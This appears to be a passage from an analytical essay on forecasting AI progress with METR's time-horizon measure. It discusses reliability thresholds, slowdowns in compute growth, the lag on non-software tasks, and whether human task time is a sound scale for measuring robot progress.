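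Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each system's general ability at the tasks, and after rescaling, those estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly. The problem is expressing that ability in hours. Predicting when systems will reach a month-long horizon requires assuming that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate between a day and a month, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to take that for granted. Another stretch where difficulty barely rises would bring the month-long horizon sooner, and a stretch where it rises steeply would delay it.

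### Half the time and four-fifths of the time

Few people would let a system that fails half the time do a day's work without checking the result. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time, were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon of 320 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 64 minutes. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about a minute and a half.

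METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, and the last figure deserves little weight. METR estimates that measuring them would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults, because if 2% were impossible, no system could reach 99%.

Even the 80% figures depend a good deal on the shape of the curve. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. This was partly because the model occasionally failed very easy tasks. Fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR showed this by recalculating the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. With these better results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

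METR's alternative curves raised recent 80% horizons by up to 100%. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, puts the error at about an order of magnitude. Given this disagreement, a forecaster can say that the tasks models complete reliably are much shorter than those they complete half the time, but can't say precisely how much shorter.

Performance on real work may lag further. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own use of AI to argue that systems manage far shorter tasks inside the companies than benchmarks imply. Naam reports that the length of real tasks that systems complete with 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. METR had already warned that its tasks are tidier than most jobs and need less background knowledge.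 Naam's comparison covers only a few months, but it concerns the work that forecasters want to predict.

### If computing grows more slowly

The computing that companies use to develop AI also grew exponentially while horizons were growing. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled how horizons would change if growth in computing slowed. In their model, a system's horizon depends on how much computing went into training it and how efficient its algorithms are, and improving algorithms requires experiments that also use computing. Since horizons and computing had both grown at steady rates, the model makes their growth rates proportional, so if computing takes twice as long to double, horizons do too.

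Whitfill and colleagues checked part of their theory with two families of language models, each with one basic design in several sizes. The horizon rose with the amount of computing used in training, in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

OpenAI projected that its compute would grow at about the old rate until 2028, then more slowly. Under those projections, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. The delay is longer for the 80% horizon because it has more doublings left when the slowdown begins. Suppose the doubling time lengthens from seven months to 14 when the 50% horizon is two doublings short of a month. Each remaining doubling then takes seven months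 longer, which delays that milestone by 14 months. An 80% horizon one-fifth as long has 4.3 doublings left, so its delay is about 30 months.

The forecast looks weaker for 50% success than it did in 2025. On the 89-day trend, the 50% horizon would already be longer than a month when OpenAI's projected slowdown starts. METR's report on Anthropic challenges the forecast more fundamentally, because METR is confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the acceleration there. Whitfill and colleagues had assumed that computing, not research labour, limits progress in algorithms, and they say their model stops applying if AI systems can speed up their own development without more computing. The seven-year delay is therefore best read as conditional on computing remaining the main constraint.

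### Outside software

METR applied its method to other subjects in 2025 and found similar exponential trends, but the time horizons differed widely. Those in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the systems were poor at interpreting images. *Where's my ten minute AGI* cites a test of simple computer tasks, with a median human time of about 112 seconds, in which people succeeded about 73% of the time and the best AI systems a little over 40%. Yet AI systems could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

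If two kinds of task improve at the same rate, the weaker one follows the stronger after a fixed delay. A 40- to 100-fold gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which would take 16 to 19 months at the recent rate for software and about three to three and a half years at the long-run rate. Forecasters could then use the trend in software, shifted by that delay, to predict the trend elsewhere.

A METR author estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, roughly a sixtieth of the 122 minutes the same model managed on METR's original software tasks. This single measurement doesn't show the rate of change. A forecaster would need the same test on earlier and later systems to know whether performance at making coffee was improving as fast as performance on software tasks or falling further behind.

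### Converting reliability into a doubling time

A forecaster can roughly estimate the rate of progress in robots by converting reliability into a time horizon. Suppose a chore consists of steps that each take a person six seconds, and the robot has the same chance of success on each step, independent of the others. At 99% per step, its chance of finishing falls to one half after 69 steps, so its 50% horizon is about seven minutes. At 99.9%, the horizon is about 69 minutes. Each tenfold cut in the error rate therefore multiplies the horizon by about ten, or 3.3 doublings.

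Brooks's rule that each extra nine of reliability takes ten years then implies a doubling time of three years. In the rough record of driverless cars, the distance between failures grew about 10,000-fold from 2005 to 2026, which is a doubling time of 19 months.

| Trend | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months |
| METR's software tasks since 2019 | 196 days | 21 months |
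| Driverless cars, 2005–2026 | About 19 months | About 5 years |
| Brooks's rule of thumb | About 3 years | 10 years |

By these figures, physical machines have improved three to twelve times more slowly than software. The comparison is crude, because the figure for cars and Brooks's rule are both rough. Robots that use vision-language-action models may be improving faster than either suggests, because they benefit directly from better language and vision models. Even so, a forecaster who applied the 89-day doubling time to household robots would need to explain why household robots would improve so much faster than cars did.

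### Why human time is a doubtful scale for robots

The conversion assumes that longer chores are harder because they have more steps. For a robot, the number of steps may matter less than what each step requires. A person can find a key among coins in a pocket in a few seconds, but needs a long shift to sort several thousand packages. Sorting the packages is much easier for a robot. By Moravec's paradox, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

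Unfamiliar surroundings cause a similar problem. Someone who can load a dishwasher takes about as long in a friend's kitchen as at home. For a robot, the unfamiliar kitchen may be the hardest part of the task, but a scale based on human time would score the task about the same in both kitchens.

METR's definition of a task would also reduce the task length credited to some of the best demonstrations. It treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because people could divide the work among themselves. Physical Intelligence's robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, but by this rule its task lasted only as long as it took to make one drink. The rule is sensible, since otherwise a factory arm repeating one movement would have a horizon of years, but a robot's horizon would reflect little of the endurance that Moravec's customers wanted.

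Nguyen and Fithian think robotics could benefit greatly from an understandable scale of progress, but suggest that human time may not be the best one. Researchers could test this with their method by giving the same chores to several robots, using the failures to work out which chores were hardest, and checking whether human time predicted the ranking. When METR tried its own method on questions about videos, human time was only weakly related to success, and METR doubted that the horizon was a sound measure there. That result is discouraging for robotics because robots constantly have to interpret moving images.

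Collecting the data would be slow as well. METR says that about 1,000 attempts at its software tasks should in theory take about a day. A robot working as fast as a person would need 300 hours to attempt each of 300 ten-minute chores six times, and someone would have to reset the kitchen 1,800 times. Measuring a trend also requires testing old machines on new tasks. METR could rerun many older models when it enlarged its task set, but a robotics laboratory would need old robots in working order.

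Forecasters could instead time a skilled person doing the chore by controlling the robot remotely. This would account for the robot's clumsy hands and limited cameras, which the time a person takes by hand does not. If even a good operator couldn't finish a chore, better software alone would not be enough. But the scale would change whenever a company improved the robot's body, so a forecaster would still need a fixed set of chores to compare one year's robots with the next.
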